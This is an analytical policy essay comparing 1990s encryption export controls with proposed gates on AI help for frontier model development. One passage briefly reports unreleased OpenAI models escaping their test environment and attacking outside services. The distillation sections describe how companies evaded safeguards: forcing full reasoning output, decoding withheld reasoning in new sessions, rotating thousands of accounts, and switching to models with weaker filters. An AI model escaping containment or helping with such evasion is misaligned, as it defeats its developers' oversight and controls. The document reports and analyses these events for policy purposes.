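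Baker thinks the argument about foreign sales deserved more scrutiny than it got. He suggested that the keys for products sold in Turkey could have been held there and released by Turkish courts. That might have reassured some governments, but it would not have helped Turkish customers who distrusted their own government.

### Reading requests without a key

Police needed key escrow because they were not a party to the calls they wanted to hear. The provider of a hosted AI model is a party to every exchange. It has to read a request to answer it, so there is no key to store and no access field to forge. A Clipper user could also have encrypted her message with another cipher first, but a customer can't do that with code she wants debugged, because the model has to read it. She can still disguise the work or split it up, but the provider can look for patterns across past requests. Anthropic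 does this to detect misuse of Fable 5, and has promised to notify the government of significant cases.

The first weakness of escrow therefore largely disappears, because customers want the model and the monitoring comes with it. Earlier online services offer a precedent, since people who would never have bought a Clipper phone kept their email on computers that belonged to someone else. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe PRISM, a programme under which the NSA had collected email, chats and files from Google, Facebook, Apple and others since 2007. It had contributed to more than 77,000 intelligence reports. Google and Apple denied taking part. Jarvis and Martin suggest that this kind of access probably removed the need for anything like escrow.

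The second weakness remains, because an engineer who runs an open-weight model on her own machines leaves no record with any provider. Open models lag behind closed ones, so she gives up some capability, whereas someone who avoided Clipper in 1993 gave up little and saved money. But a company that wants to build frontier models already has the computers and the skill to run an open one, so the people a development gate is meant to monitor can avoid it most easily.

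Foreign customers have reason to distrust American AI models too. A German carmaker that sends its code to an American model is relying on a company that has promised to share information with American officials. There is little sign yet that this drives customers away. Use of Chinese models on one popular marketplace surged in June, but *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios) attributes the surge to cost.

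Theft of a log of requests to an AI model would do more harm than theft of escrowed keys, because the thief would already have the text, while someone who stole an escrowed key still had to intercept the calls. When companies use AI to help develop their own models, the log would include their training code, and the provider holding it would be a competitor. The provider could delete the log after a few days, but then it couldn't detect a project that takes months.

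Monitoring an open-weight model would require a mechanism in the hardware, as Clipper did. Gomes's proposal to build safeguards into AI chips is the closest modern equivalent. Foreign buyers would distrust these chips as they distrusted Clipper, and if officials could control the chips remotely, the keys would be a valuable target for thieves. The chips would be harder to avoid than Clipper, though, because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, while any competent programmer can write a cipher.

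### Testing models before release

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sought a different kind of access. Officials would examine models before release and would not see customers' conversations. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model" (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, 2026). They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers by 1 August (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). Under the framework, a developer gives the government a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted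 partners get it (R&D World, 2026).

Trump expressly disclaimed any power to require a licence, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). The order's framework is voluntary, as Clipper was, and in both cases the pressure came from export controls. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's new models. Then the White House asked OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, more than a month before the framework's deadline, OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.6 would go first to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government, RANE reports. OpenAI objected to this arrangement as a "long-term default". Officials now had a say in who the first customers were, which went beyond the early look described in the order.

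GPT-5.6 is no longer OpenAI's leading model, and the company's newer Astra models are on general sale. Powerful models are still released in stages, now partly as a matter of OpenAI's own policy. Companies have also committed to keep giving the government early access, and Anthropic promised staff and computing power for the testing. Participation was still formally voluntary in July, when Kessler warned about companies that stayed out.

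This arrangement should last better than escrow did. Clipper needed millions of buyers, while the United States has only about five frontier developers, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Customers abroad have less to fear from a test of the model than from a copy of their keys. The main drawback is delay. R&D World cites a median gap of 49 days between a leading laboratory's frontier releases in 2026, so a review that held up a finished model for the full 30 days would take up more than half of that gap. Developers in China don't have to wait, and cheap open-weight models were below the order's threshold in June.

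For AI-assisted model development, the order has two gaps. The test measures hacking, so a model could be excellent at writing training code and still escape review. The 30 days are also counted back from release, and a developer's own engineers may have been using the model for months by then. Closing the first gap would require a measure of how much a model speeds up AI research, and Khan notes that there is no agreed measure. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed stronger testing. OpenAI would make it mandatory, but the evaluators in the Commerce Department could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. Anthropic would let the government block or reverse deployment of a model that failed, as it can with unsafe aircraft. As Khan describes them, both plans centre on release or deployment, so the second gap would probably remain unless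 "deployment" included use by a company's own staff.

### What a record of requests can show

A development gate that relies on logging, reporting and government access should give officials a good view of honest customers but only a partial view of everyone else. A company secretly building a rival model would probably use the best hosted model for routine programming and an open-weight model for any work that would reveal the project. Its log would look like an ordinary software firm's, and officials who assumed the log was complete could be worse informed than if they had none.

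Government access through AI companies will probably last as long as it costs them little business. Escrow ended when American firms concluded that it would cost them foreign sales, and most frontier developers now sell worldwide. Jarvis and Martin think that Snowden's disclosures pushed American companies to show foreign customers some independence from Washington, and that this probably contributed to Apple's refusal to unlock an iPhone for the FBI in 2016. If a leak showed officials routinely reading foreign customers' AI requests, the companies that now offer early access and shared reports would have the same reason to resist.

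## What the cryptography controls achieved and why they were dropped

Support for key escrow collapsed in 1997, and the limits on key length ended in January 2000. This does not necessarily mean the controls failed, because governments also drop policies that worked for a time and then became too burdensome. In the mid-1990s senior American intelligence officials accepted that their ability to read foreign messages would decline in the long run. The National Academies committee that interviewed them for its 1996 study concluded that the export rules were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government watch and influence what companies developed. Given those aims, how much delay and visibility the controls provided matters more than whether they kept strong encryption from foreigners for good.

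### What foreigners could get

By 1999 foreign buyers had many alternatives to American encryption. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 at the end of 1997. At least 167 used ciphers with longer keys than DES. Britain made the most (139), followed by Germany (104), and the list also included Iran and Russia. The researchers came from George Washington University and the security company Network Associates. Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobby group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the work.

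The count treats a program with ten users like one with a million, and some of the growth came from better searching. Mexico went from one product to six because the team discovered a company that made five. Quality also varied. The 1996 committee read the manuals of some foreign products and found one that advised users to choose a made-up word such as "billbum" as a key, and another with a master password that the vendor held. But Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products comparable on average. American programs had weaknesses too, and an amateur reviewer with ordinary programming tools opened the protected files of four out of eight popular ones in less than two hours.

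Some of the best work took place abroad because of the rules. Eric Young, a programmer in Australia, wrote SSLeay, a free implementation of the web's encryption protocol with full-strength ciphers. At the end of 1998, RSA Data Security hired Young and his collaborator Tim Hudson to work for it in Australia, and other programmers turned SSLeay into OpenSSL, which much of the web later relied on. The OpenBSD operating system project was based in Canada, and programmers outside the United States wrote its cryptographic code. Canada, like other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, exempted public-domain software from its export controls, so the project could ship strong encryption to anyone.

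Companies also had legal ways around the rules. An American firm could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, who added the encryption and resold it. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold software that sent an export-grade browser's traffic through its own 128-bit encryption, so customers could use the American browser without the 40-bit limit. Large foreign governments mostly designed their own ciphers anyway. The controls therefore failed to keep strong encryption from anyone who made an effort to get it.

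### How much delay the controls caused

Most people made no effort to get encryption. In January 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA reported that they had found no general-purpose program with built-in encryption from a foreign manufacturer. Customers usually bought American word processors and email programs, and more than half of the world's sales of information technology came from the United States. A rule that bound a few American companies therefore reached most of the world's users. This suited the NSA, which cared about how widely people used encryption. The committee thought that two foreign copies of a program like PGP posed no plausible threat to national security, but that 20 million might.

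Diffie and Landau explain why it mattered how many people encrypted. An interception device has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. Encryption marks a message as interesting when hardly anyone uses it, but if many people encrypt, even with weak ciphers, the device can't select messages by content and the eavesdropper's disks fill up. Diffie and Landau opposed the controls but called them "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of cryptography, at home as well as abroad.

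It is harder to establish how much of this was due to the export rules, because cost and indifference also kept use low. Americans could legally buy any encryption they liked, but few used it either. The committee attributed the low use to some combination of these causes. The comparison with Americans is imperfect, because the rules also weakened what American companies sold at home. The FBI told the committee that export controls "may well have slowed the speed, proliferation, and volume" of encryption sales in the United States. One company expected trouble with licences and removed every cryptographic feature from a product, even the login checks that the rules exempted.

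Two further facts suggest that indifference limited the use of encryption more than the export rules did. First, from 1992 mass-market programs with 40-bit keys could be exported with little delay. If the rules had been the main obstacle, much foreign traffic would have had at least weak encryption, but most had none. Second, little changed when the rules were dropped. In August 2000 Diffie and Landau described the share of the world's communications protected by cryptography as minuscule. The share of pages loaded in Firefox that arrived encrypted didn't reach half until around the beginning of 2017. By then Edward Snowden's disclosures had made people worry about surveillance, and the non-profit Let's Encrypt was giving away the certificates that websites once had to buy.

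The export rules may still be partly to blame for those later years. Encryption is most useful when nearly everybody has it, so a rule that discourages the first users can hold back the rest. Organisations are also slow to replace software their business depends on, and many chose theirs in the 1990s. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), an international survey of encryption policy, described export controls as the most powerful obstacle to the spread of encryption. The rules probably explain most of the weak encryption in American products before 2000, and a much smaller part of the traffic that had no encryption at all.

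### What the government learned, and what industry lost

The controls worked best as a source of information. A company that wanted permission to export had to explain its product to the NSA, often before it had finished the design, and sometimes had to hand over source code. The committee warned that this advantage depended on American companies staying ahead, since the government had no such access to foreign products.

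Industry groups produced large estimates of the cost. These are the main ones that the committee collected:

| Who made the estimate | What it measured | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association, citing a survey | Known losses in 1993 | $160 million |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | Revenue at risk because companies could not export software as strong as DES | $6–9 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Sales of cryptographic products at risk in 2000 | $3–6 billion |
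| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Sales of related computer systems at risk in 2000 | $30–60 billion |

All three groups represented companies that wanted the rules relaxed. Ray Ozzie, who presented the Business Software Alliance's figure to Congress, ran the company that developed Lotus Notes. National security officials thought industry's claims were considerably overstated. The committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, and could say only that it was at least a few hundred million dollars a year.

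The estimates varied so much because nobody could define a lost sale. A foreign customer who expects delays may never invite an American company to bid, and the company never learns of it. If the company does bid and lose, the reason may have been price. Weak encryption may also lose a company the sale of a whole email system, not just the encryption in it. Companies also had reason to keep quiet about their losses, and several told the committee in confidence that they feared criticising the controls publicly would harm their next licence application.

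Individual cases are more informative than the totals. Hoffman and colleagues quote a 1998 report by advisers to the Commerce Department about Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. It offered German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and used that to win half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, but because of the controls, American companies lost sales of the rest of the product too.

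The controls were not the only reason for foreign competition, though. In 1997 half of the companies that made or distributed encryption products were foreign. *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey* (Schneier, 2016) found that two-thirds of the 619 organisations selling such products were outside the United States. The two surveys used different methods, but they give no sign that the foreign industry declined once American companies could compete freely.

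### The advice of 1996

A National Academies committee weighed this evidence. Thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances and saw classified material, but judged that the main arguments did not depend on it. The committee's report concluded that widespread private use of cryptography was inevitable in the long run and, on balance, desirable. Export controls could slow the spread of products but could not contain knowledge. The committee recommended that the government gradually relax the controls without abolishing them, and allow companies to export DES.

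It also warned that the government had only a short time to influence which encryption the world adopted, and that companies would go ahead without it if customers disliked its policies. The rules had hardly changed since 1992, long enough for companies to have brought out several generations of a product. The Clinton administration's offer of December 1996 fell short of this advice because it tied DES exports to a promise of key recovery. The administration dropped that condition during 1998.

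### Why the government gave way

No single event ended the controls. Each of several changes made the next concession easier.

At the end of 1996, control over exports of commercial encryption moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which exists to promote trade and now had to defend the rules to the companies they harmed. Diffie and Landau observe that the staff moved too, so many people expected the same decisions as before. President Clinton also exempted encryption from the legal requirement that Commerce normally consider whether foreigners can buy an equivalent product elsewhere. But Commerce began to make exceptions for whole groups of customers, such as banks, hospitals and online shops, and each exception made it harder to explain why the remaining customers should have weak encryption.

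The administration then tried to get other countries to match its rules. The Wassenaar Arrangement's members agree on a common list of goods to control, but each government decides which exports to license. Before December 1998 the list exempted mass-market software, which the United States controlled but many of its allies did not. After two years of American effort, the 33 members agreed in Vienna on 3 December to exempt all encryption with keys of up to 56 bits and mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits, and to control mass-market products with longer keys.

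The American and German governments described the agreement in opposite ways. David Aaron, the American negotiator, said that it went "a long way toward leveling the playing field" (USIS Washington File, *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (1998)). The German government announced that the members had relaxed export controls and that there would be no key recovery (*German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (1998)). The IAB's *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998), issued on behalf of two bodies that oversee internet standards, deplored the change as a new restriction.

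The German reading proved more accurate. The 64-bit limit would expire after two years unless every member agreed to renew it. *Notice to Exporters* (1998), from Canada's Department of Foreign Affairs and International Trade, shows how little the limit constrained a government that disliked it. Three weeks after the meeting, the department announced that it would issue a general permit for mass-market software with keys of up to 128 bits. Canada would thus follow the new list and still let its companies sell strong encryption. According to BIS, the members later dropped the limit, and the United States changed its own rules to match.

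In January 1999 France, which had been the strictest Western democracy on encryption, reversed its policy. It had required people who wanted strong encryption to deposit their keys with an approved third party, and it now planned to let everyone use keys of up to 128 bits. Washington lost its most useful example of an ally with tough rules. More than half the members of the House of Representatives sponsored the Security and Freedom through Encryption Act, which would have removed most of the controls. Online shopping was growing quickly, and shops and their customers needed strong encryption across borders. In May a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, though its order never took effect.

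The White House announced its new policy on 16 September 1999. Officials would review a product once before sale, companies would report some exports afterwards, and the government would keep control over strong encryption sold to foreign governments. Under the January 2000 rule, a company could sell a product to any private customer 30 days after asking for a review, unless officials objected. Companies could also sell foreign governments any product that was available to the public in shops.

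These events came so close together that nobody can measure how much each one mattered. The best evidence is for the allies' influence, because the government documented its reasoning. Allies had refused to adopt American rules in 1998, and within two years the United States was adjusting its rules to theirs. In the January rule, the Bureau of Export Administration acknowledged that American companies feared a European Union (EU) plan to let encryption move freely among its members and some other countries. The bureau promised to act if the plan took effect. In October it removed the 30-day wait, and the special treatment of government buyers, for exports to the EU and eight other countries, including Japan and Australia.

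Governments gained many new powers after the attacks of September 2001, but Diffie and Landau concluded in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that the loosening of cryptography controls had survived.

### What remains

The United States never abolished its encryption controls. Companies still have to submit some products, chiefly network equipment and other specialised items, for review before exporting them, and file regular reports on some sales. Exports to embargoed countries remain restricted, and some sales to foreign governments need a licence. The *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* states that licences were still required after the liberalisation for "cryptanalytic items", which are tools for breaking encryption, and for software with a deliberate opening into which customers could insert their own cryptography.

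The government therefore kept the parts that gave it information and those that restricted tools with few commercial buyers. The 2002 report describes cryptanalytic items as tools that people in ordinary business don't normally use. Online shops didn't need them, so no industry campaigned to lift the controls on them. The government dropped the controls that restricted large companies' sales to millions of customers.

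### Does help with frontier models share these conditions?

The controls became expensive mainly because of mass commercial demand for encryption. By 1998 business customers expected it in many kinds of software and would reject a product without it. AI as a whole has demand on that scale, and the June 2026 order, which took two entire models away from everyone, lasted 18 days. Demand for help with building frontier models is not on that scale. Anthropic's filter was meant to affect very few requests, so most customers have no reason to complain about it. In this respect a narrow restriction on help with AI development looks more like the surviving control on code-breaking tools than the abandoned one on browsers.

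Demand can change, however. When Admiral Inman asked in the 1970s who outside governments wanted encryption, he could think only of drug dealers. Twenty years later, banks and bookshops wanted it. If ordinary companies start training large models of their own, the filtered work will become ordinary work too. The filter would also affect ordinary work if it caught much more than its makers intended.

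Frontier AI has fewer foreign suppliers than encryption had. Hoffman and colleagues found 512 foreign companies that made or sold encryption products, and a firm like Brokat could become a serious competitor within four years. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year, so few countries can produce a new competitor. In 2001, after the liberalisation, the Bureau of Industry and Security still argued that encryption controls could be very effective because a small group of companies supplied much of the world. That argument fits frontier AI much better than it fitted encryption. But a single Chinese company that publishes its weights can supply everyone, as Eric Young did from Australia with SSLeay. Such a model is some months behind the leading ones, whereas SSLeay's ciphers were as strong as any that Americans could buy.

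Allies' refusal to match American rules matters less for AI than it did for cryptography, because most allies have no frontier developer whose exports could undercut American companies. They are customers, and the June order gave them a reason to look for other suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to use open-weight models as a hedge and to pool their resources. Following that advice would enlarge the market for the Chinese models that compete with gated American ones.

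China's cooperation matters most. In 1998 the United States had to persuade 32 other governments, many of them allies, and the limit they agreed to could lapse after two years. To keep help with frontier models scarce, the United States would have to persuade a rival whose companies gain business whenever American companies turn customers away.

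## Where the comparison with cryptography breaks down

People who expect development gates to fail often point to cryptography. The old controls did cause years of delay, so "failed" is a little strong. Even if we accept the word, the argument works only if AI resembles encryption in the ways that wore the controls down. It needs four premises:

1. Anyone can copy the restricted technology at almost no cost.
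2. Anyone can use it on ordinary equipment.
3. Nearly everyone needs it, so restricting it makes powerful enemies.
4. Enough people outside the controller's reach have the skill to build it themselves.

All four were true of encryption by the late 1990s. They are much less true of help with building frontier models, though AI has some weaknesses that ciphers never had.

### Copying

Volunteers could scan PGP because its source code filled only about 6,000 pages. Willison reports that the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, which would fill about a billion pages at 1,500 bytes each, but the file can be downloaded over a gigabit internet connection in about three and a half hours. Published weights can therefore spread easily, as PGP did. The weights of the leading American models, however, are on their developers' servers, and outsiders have no copy to pass on.

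That protection depends on the servers' security. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, concluded in a 2026 report on the automation of AI research that well-resourced, state-backed attackers can already steal weights and that companies can't yet prevent it. The report cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that a highly secure data centre for running models would cost $37–50 million as a proof of concept and $277–345 million at full scale. Money is not the obstacle, since the large cloud companies will spend about $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

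The theft of a frontier model would also have different effects from the release of PGP. A government that stole one would probably keep quiet and use it. A rival state might gain a great deal this way, but a careless start-up would gain nothing unless the thief published the file.

### Chips

An ordinary home computer could run PGP, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 of Nvidia's H20 chips to run Kimi K3, according to Tom's Hardware. An analyst quoted in Ji and Pedone's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* thought running it well takes newer Nvidia equipment costing $4 million to $6 million a rack. Training takes far more chips, and Moonshot used 20,000 from Nvidia in Alibaba's cloud to train the model, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by The Next Web. Alibaba disputes the type of chip but not its deal with Moonshot.

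The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. This control works on physical objects, which nobody can post on a website, so it should hold better than the encryption rules did. The evidence is mixed. IFP estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power, but only about a tenfold advantage in the computing power that each country's developers can use. It gives four reasons:

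- Washington has approved sales of some powerful chips to China, including Nvidia's H200.
- Smugglers bring in others.
- Foreign factories may make chips for Chinese front companies.
- Chinese developers can legally rent the best American chips from cloud services abroad.

In July, Michael Kratsios, the top White House technology official, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300s, among Nvidia's most advanced chips, and of using such chips in Thailand, Chiacu reported for Reuters. Renting the chips in Thailand may have been lawful, but acquiring the servers might not have been. Schwartz reported in *The Information* that BIS was investigating.

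IFP credits the chip controls with a lead of about eight months for American models. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue instead that three years of tightening rules brought no lasting gap, that the gap narrowed, and that the pressure may have pushed Chinese companies to build a cheaper system of their own. When Washington allowed some H200 sales, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying the chips, to steer them towards Chinese ones. Fortune (2026) reported that Meituan, best known for delivering food, trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (another word for weights) entirely on Chinese-made chips. An analyst told the magazine that this would have been inconceivable when the controls began.

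Both readings can be factually right, because one mainly concerns computing power and the other model quality. Neither can show where China would be without the controls. Still, there are clear signs of scarcity. A source quoted by Tom's Hardware described Chinese chips as a generation or two behind Nvidia's and several months back-ordered, and Moonshot had to stop taking subscribers within days of launching Kimi K3.

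A rough calculation shows how the two readings fit together. IFP thinks the computing power needed for a given level of ability may be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips could match today's frontier within about a year if it learned the better methods as fast as the leader did, which is close to the lead IFP reports. By the same arithmetic, a hundredfold advantage would give a lead of up to two years, though IFP expects it to add only several months.

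The comparison with cryptography is weakest for chips. Controls on chips cause delay, but they restrain only some of the people a development gate is meant to restrain. A start-up in California, for example, can buy or rent all the chips it can afford.

### Who needs it

Commercial demand made the encryption rules very costly, but that demand is missing here because few organisations train frontier models. IFP names seven leading American developers, and American agencies accused six Chinese ones of copying American models this year. The group is wider than it looks, though, and includes Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi. As long as companies like these are exceptions, a narrow restriction will inconvenience few customers.

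### Skill

Cryptography required rare skills in the 1970s. By the 1990s, a competent programmer could add strong encryption to a product with free software such as SSLeay. Building a frontier model still depends on experience that no one has fully written down, such as how to tell why a training run is going wrong or which experiments are worth running. Newcomers used to have to hire people with that experience. The 2026 measurements suggest that models can now supply part of it.

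IFP divides the work into software engineering and "research taste", the judgement about what to try. The evidence is stronger for engineering. METR's data from January showed that the length of software tasks models can complete was doubling about every seven months. Anthropic's researchers found that their models now do much better than people at one task, speeding up the training of an AI model within a fixed time. On research taste, Anthropic gave its models and two human researchers five to seven days to work on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for the people. OpenAI said in September that it had built the "automated research intern" it had been aiming for, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

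Most of these results come from companies that sell the models, and the models worked in organisations where experienced people chose the problems. In the summer, evidence on the overall effect was mixed. Anthropic's tests showed its newest models above the earlier trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. By November, METR had concluded that the speed of progress had roughly doubled. A simple forecast by METR has AI doing more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

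Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that Alibaba used Claude to develop its internal software for building models, create training environments and do research on model architecture. It also reports that SenseTime, another Chinese company, used Claude to write training software and to launch and monitor training runs. These are the kind of customers that restrictions are meant to stop, and they must have found Claude's help useful. But both companies already employed skilled engineers, so their use of Claude doesn't show that a group without any could build a frontier model with its help.

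The fourth premise is therefore partly true, since many skilled people are outside any one controller's reach, but it is becoming less decisive. When only people had the skill, Eric Young could write ciphers in Australia regardless of US policy. Now some of the skill is in a model on a company's computers, and the company can refuse to supply it. As models improve, restricting access withholds more from people who have no other source, and a good open-weight model becomes more valuable to them.

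### Guessing at purpose

A model that can do most engineering work is also hard to restrict by subject. According to Anthropic, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) had Claude grade other models' answers, clean and filter data, and write and solve practice tasks. A school textbook publisher might ask for the same things. Each request contains only a small part of the project, so a filter that checks requests one at a time for frontier development has to infer the purpose of the work from little evidence.

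In biology, Anthropic found that some researchers had used Claude on compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. It concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in such work, and so can't allow all the good uses while stopping the bad ones. Anthropic's answer is to give these abilities only to users it has checked. The reasoning applies just as well to model development, but Anthropic has announced no such programme for that.

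Providers can learn more from patterns across many requests than from any single request. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are suspicious. This method works best against large operations, and companies must still decide how many honest customers to inconvenience. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that the leading companies' efforts to detect misuse have had "mixed success" and that the companies have to balance prevention against easy access.

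### Carrying the capability away

Using a language model, unlike using a cipher, can help someone make a better one, because a rival can distil the model by training its own on the answers. Developers legitimately distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but American companies forbid rivals to distil theirs, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China.

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it added much larger figures.

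| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Before 23 February 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | More than 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
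| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |

Some of the increase may reflect better detection. Other American developers have complained too. Google reported in February that one campaign had sent its Gemini model over 100,000 prompts, according to Computer Weekly. On 30 September, Ruberry reported that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of distilling models (*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). Earlier that month, the NSA, the FBI and CISA jointly warned that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with their government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

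The most valuable answers include the model's reasoning, the steps it writes out before answering. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning in full, then saved the text to train its Qwen models. Anthropic had tried to prevent this by giving customers a coded reference in place of the raw reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. Both also sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot did this almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period.

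At its peak, Alibaba's operation made nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds. An engineer who leaves a coding agent running could produce similar traffic, so a limit on each account would have to be strict to have much effect. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved to another group.

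### The replies to the distillation charges

On 21 July, Moonshot executive Huang Zhenxin denied that Kimi K3 copied an existing model and credited original design work, including a new training method that he said halves the cost of reaching the same performance (Li 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). A day later, Kratsios said the White House had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop K3. A Moonshot employee replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so the company must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

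The joke has a point, but it leaves out the three days in June when Fable 5 was on sale before the Commerce Department's order. A developer can also spend months training a model without another model's help, then use another model's answers only at the end. The timing therefore makes it less likely that K3 is a copy of Fable, but is much weaker evidence against the claim that distillation improved K3. However, Anthropic's September account of Moonshot describes requests that went overwhelmingly to Anthropic's Opus models, so the published evidence for Kratsios's claim about Fable is weaker than the evidence for distillation in general.

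When the US government first made the claim, critics complained that it had shown no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless and a double standard, and argued that many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre). In September the ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies on this ground (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry can hardly maintain both that the claims are groundless and that everyone does it, but American developers are open to criticism too. Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle with authors who accused it of downloading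 their books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026).

IFP quotes an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months to the American lead, nearly doubling it, though the industry has an interest in a high figure. Even Dean Ball, who had by then joined OpenAI and was attacking K3 in public, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that the model owed a great deal to talent, infrastructure and resources. Distillation also takes chips, and a small model gains less than a large one from training on the same answers. Kratsios himself argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

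Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, matters for restrictions on AI development help because it doesn't require asking any forbidden questions. Anthropic found that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the answers contain little about those subjects. General reasoning transfers, and it improves nearly every other ability. The same probably applies to AI engineering, so a rival that never asks about pretraining could still get a model that is better at helping with it.

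Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities but gave up when Anthropic's filters spoiled the answers. It switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. So one company's strong filter protects the model it covers, but a rival can turn to models with weaker safeguards. To do more, the American companies would have to coordinate, and IFP wants Congress to protect them from antitrust suits when they share information about campaigns like Zhipu's.

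### The interests of the gatekeeper

The officials who limited encryption did not compete with the companies they regulated. American companies lost sales because of the rules, so they spent years and a good deal of money opposing them. A company that imposes a development gate may gain from it, and the opposition comes from people with less money, such as researchers who build open models. China's Commerce Ministry also cited nearly 200 American start-ups that asked Washington not to cut off Chinese open models. Company gates will therefore probably face less political pressure than the encryption rules did, though a competitor can still win customers by refusing less.

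The same interest makes gates harder to trust. Only the provider has the full record of who asked for what, so outsiders cannot verify much of its account of a campaign. Companies may also publicly call for restraint while privately resisting it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, made that charge when explaining why he doubted the laboratories' recent calls for a slowdown. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

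### Limits on the laboratories themselves

A development gate restricts everyone except the company that runs it. Several proposals would restrict that company's use of AI to build AI. They matter because a laboratory may have its most capable models for months before the public gets them. In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. IFP notes that neither California's nor New York's new AI law would have required the company to disclose the incident.

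The same month, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development. IFP considers the word vague and suggests a definition in which experts would identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A laboratory that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and chips to safety research, or to serving customers and building applications. IFP doesn't claim that any laboratory has reached that point. It wants companies to publish more about how they automate research, and it supports bills that would make them report on models used only internally. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, would require confidential reports on the risks of internal use and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours. These requirements would help with a weakness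 in the June executive order, whose voluntary review covers at most the 30 days before a model's release.

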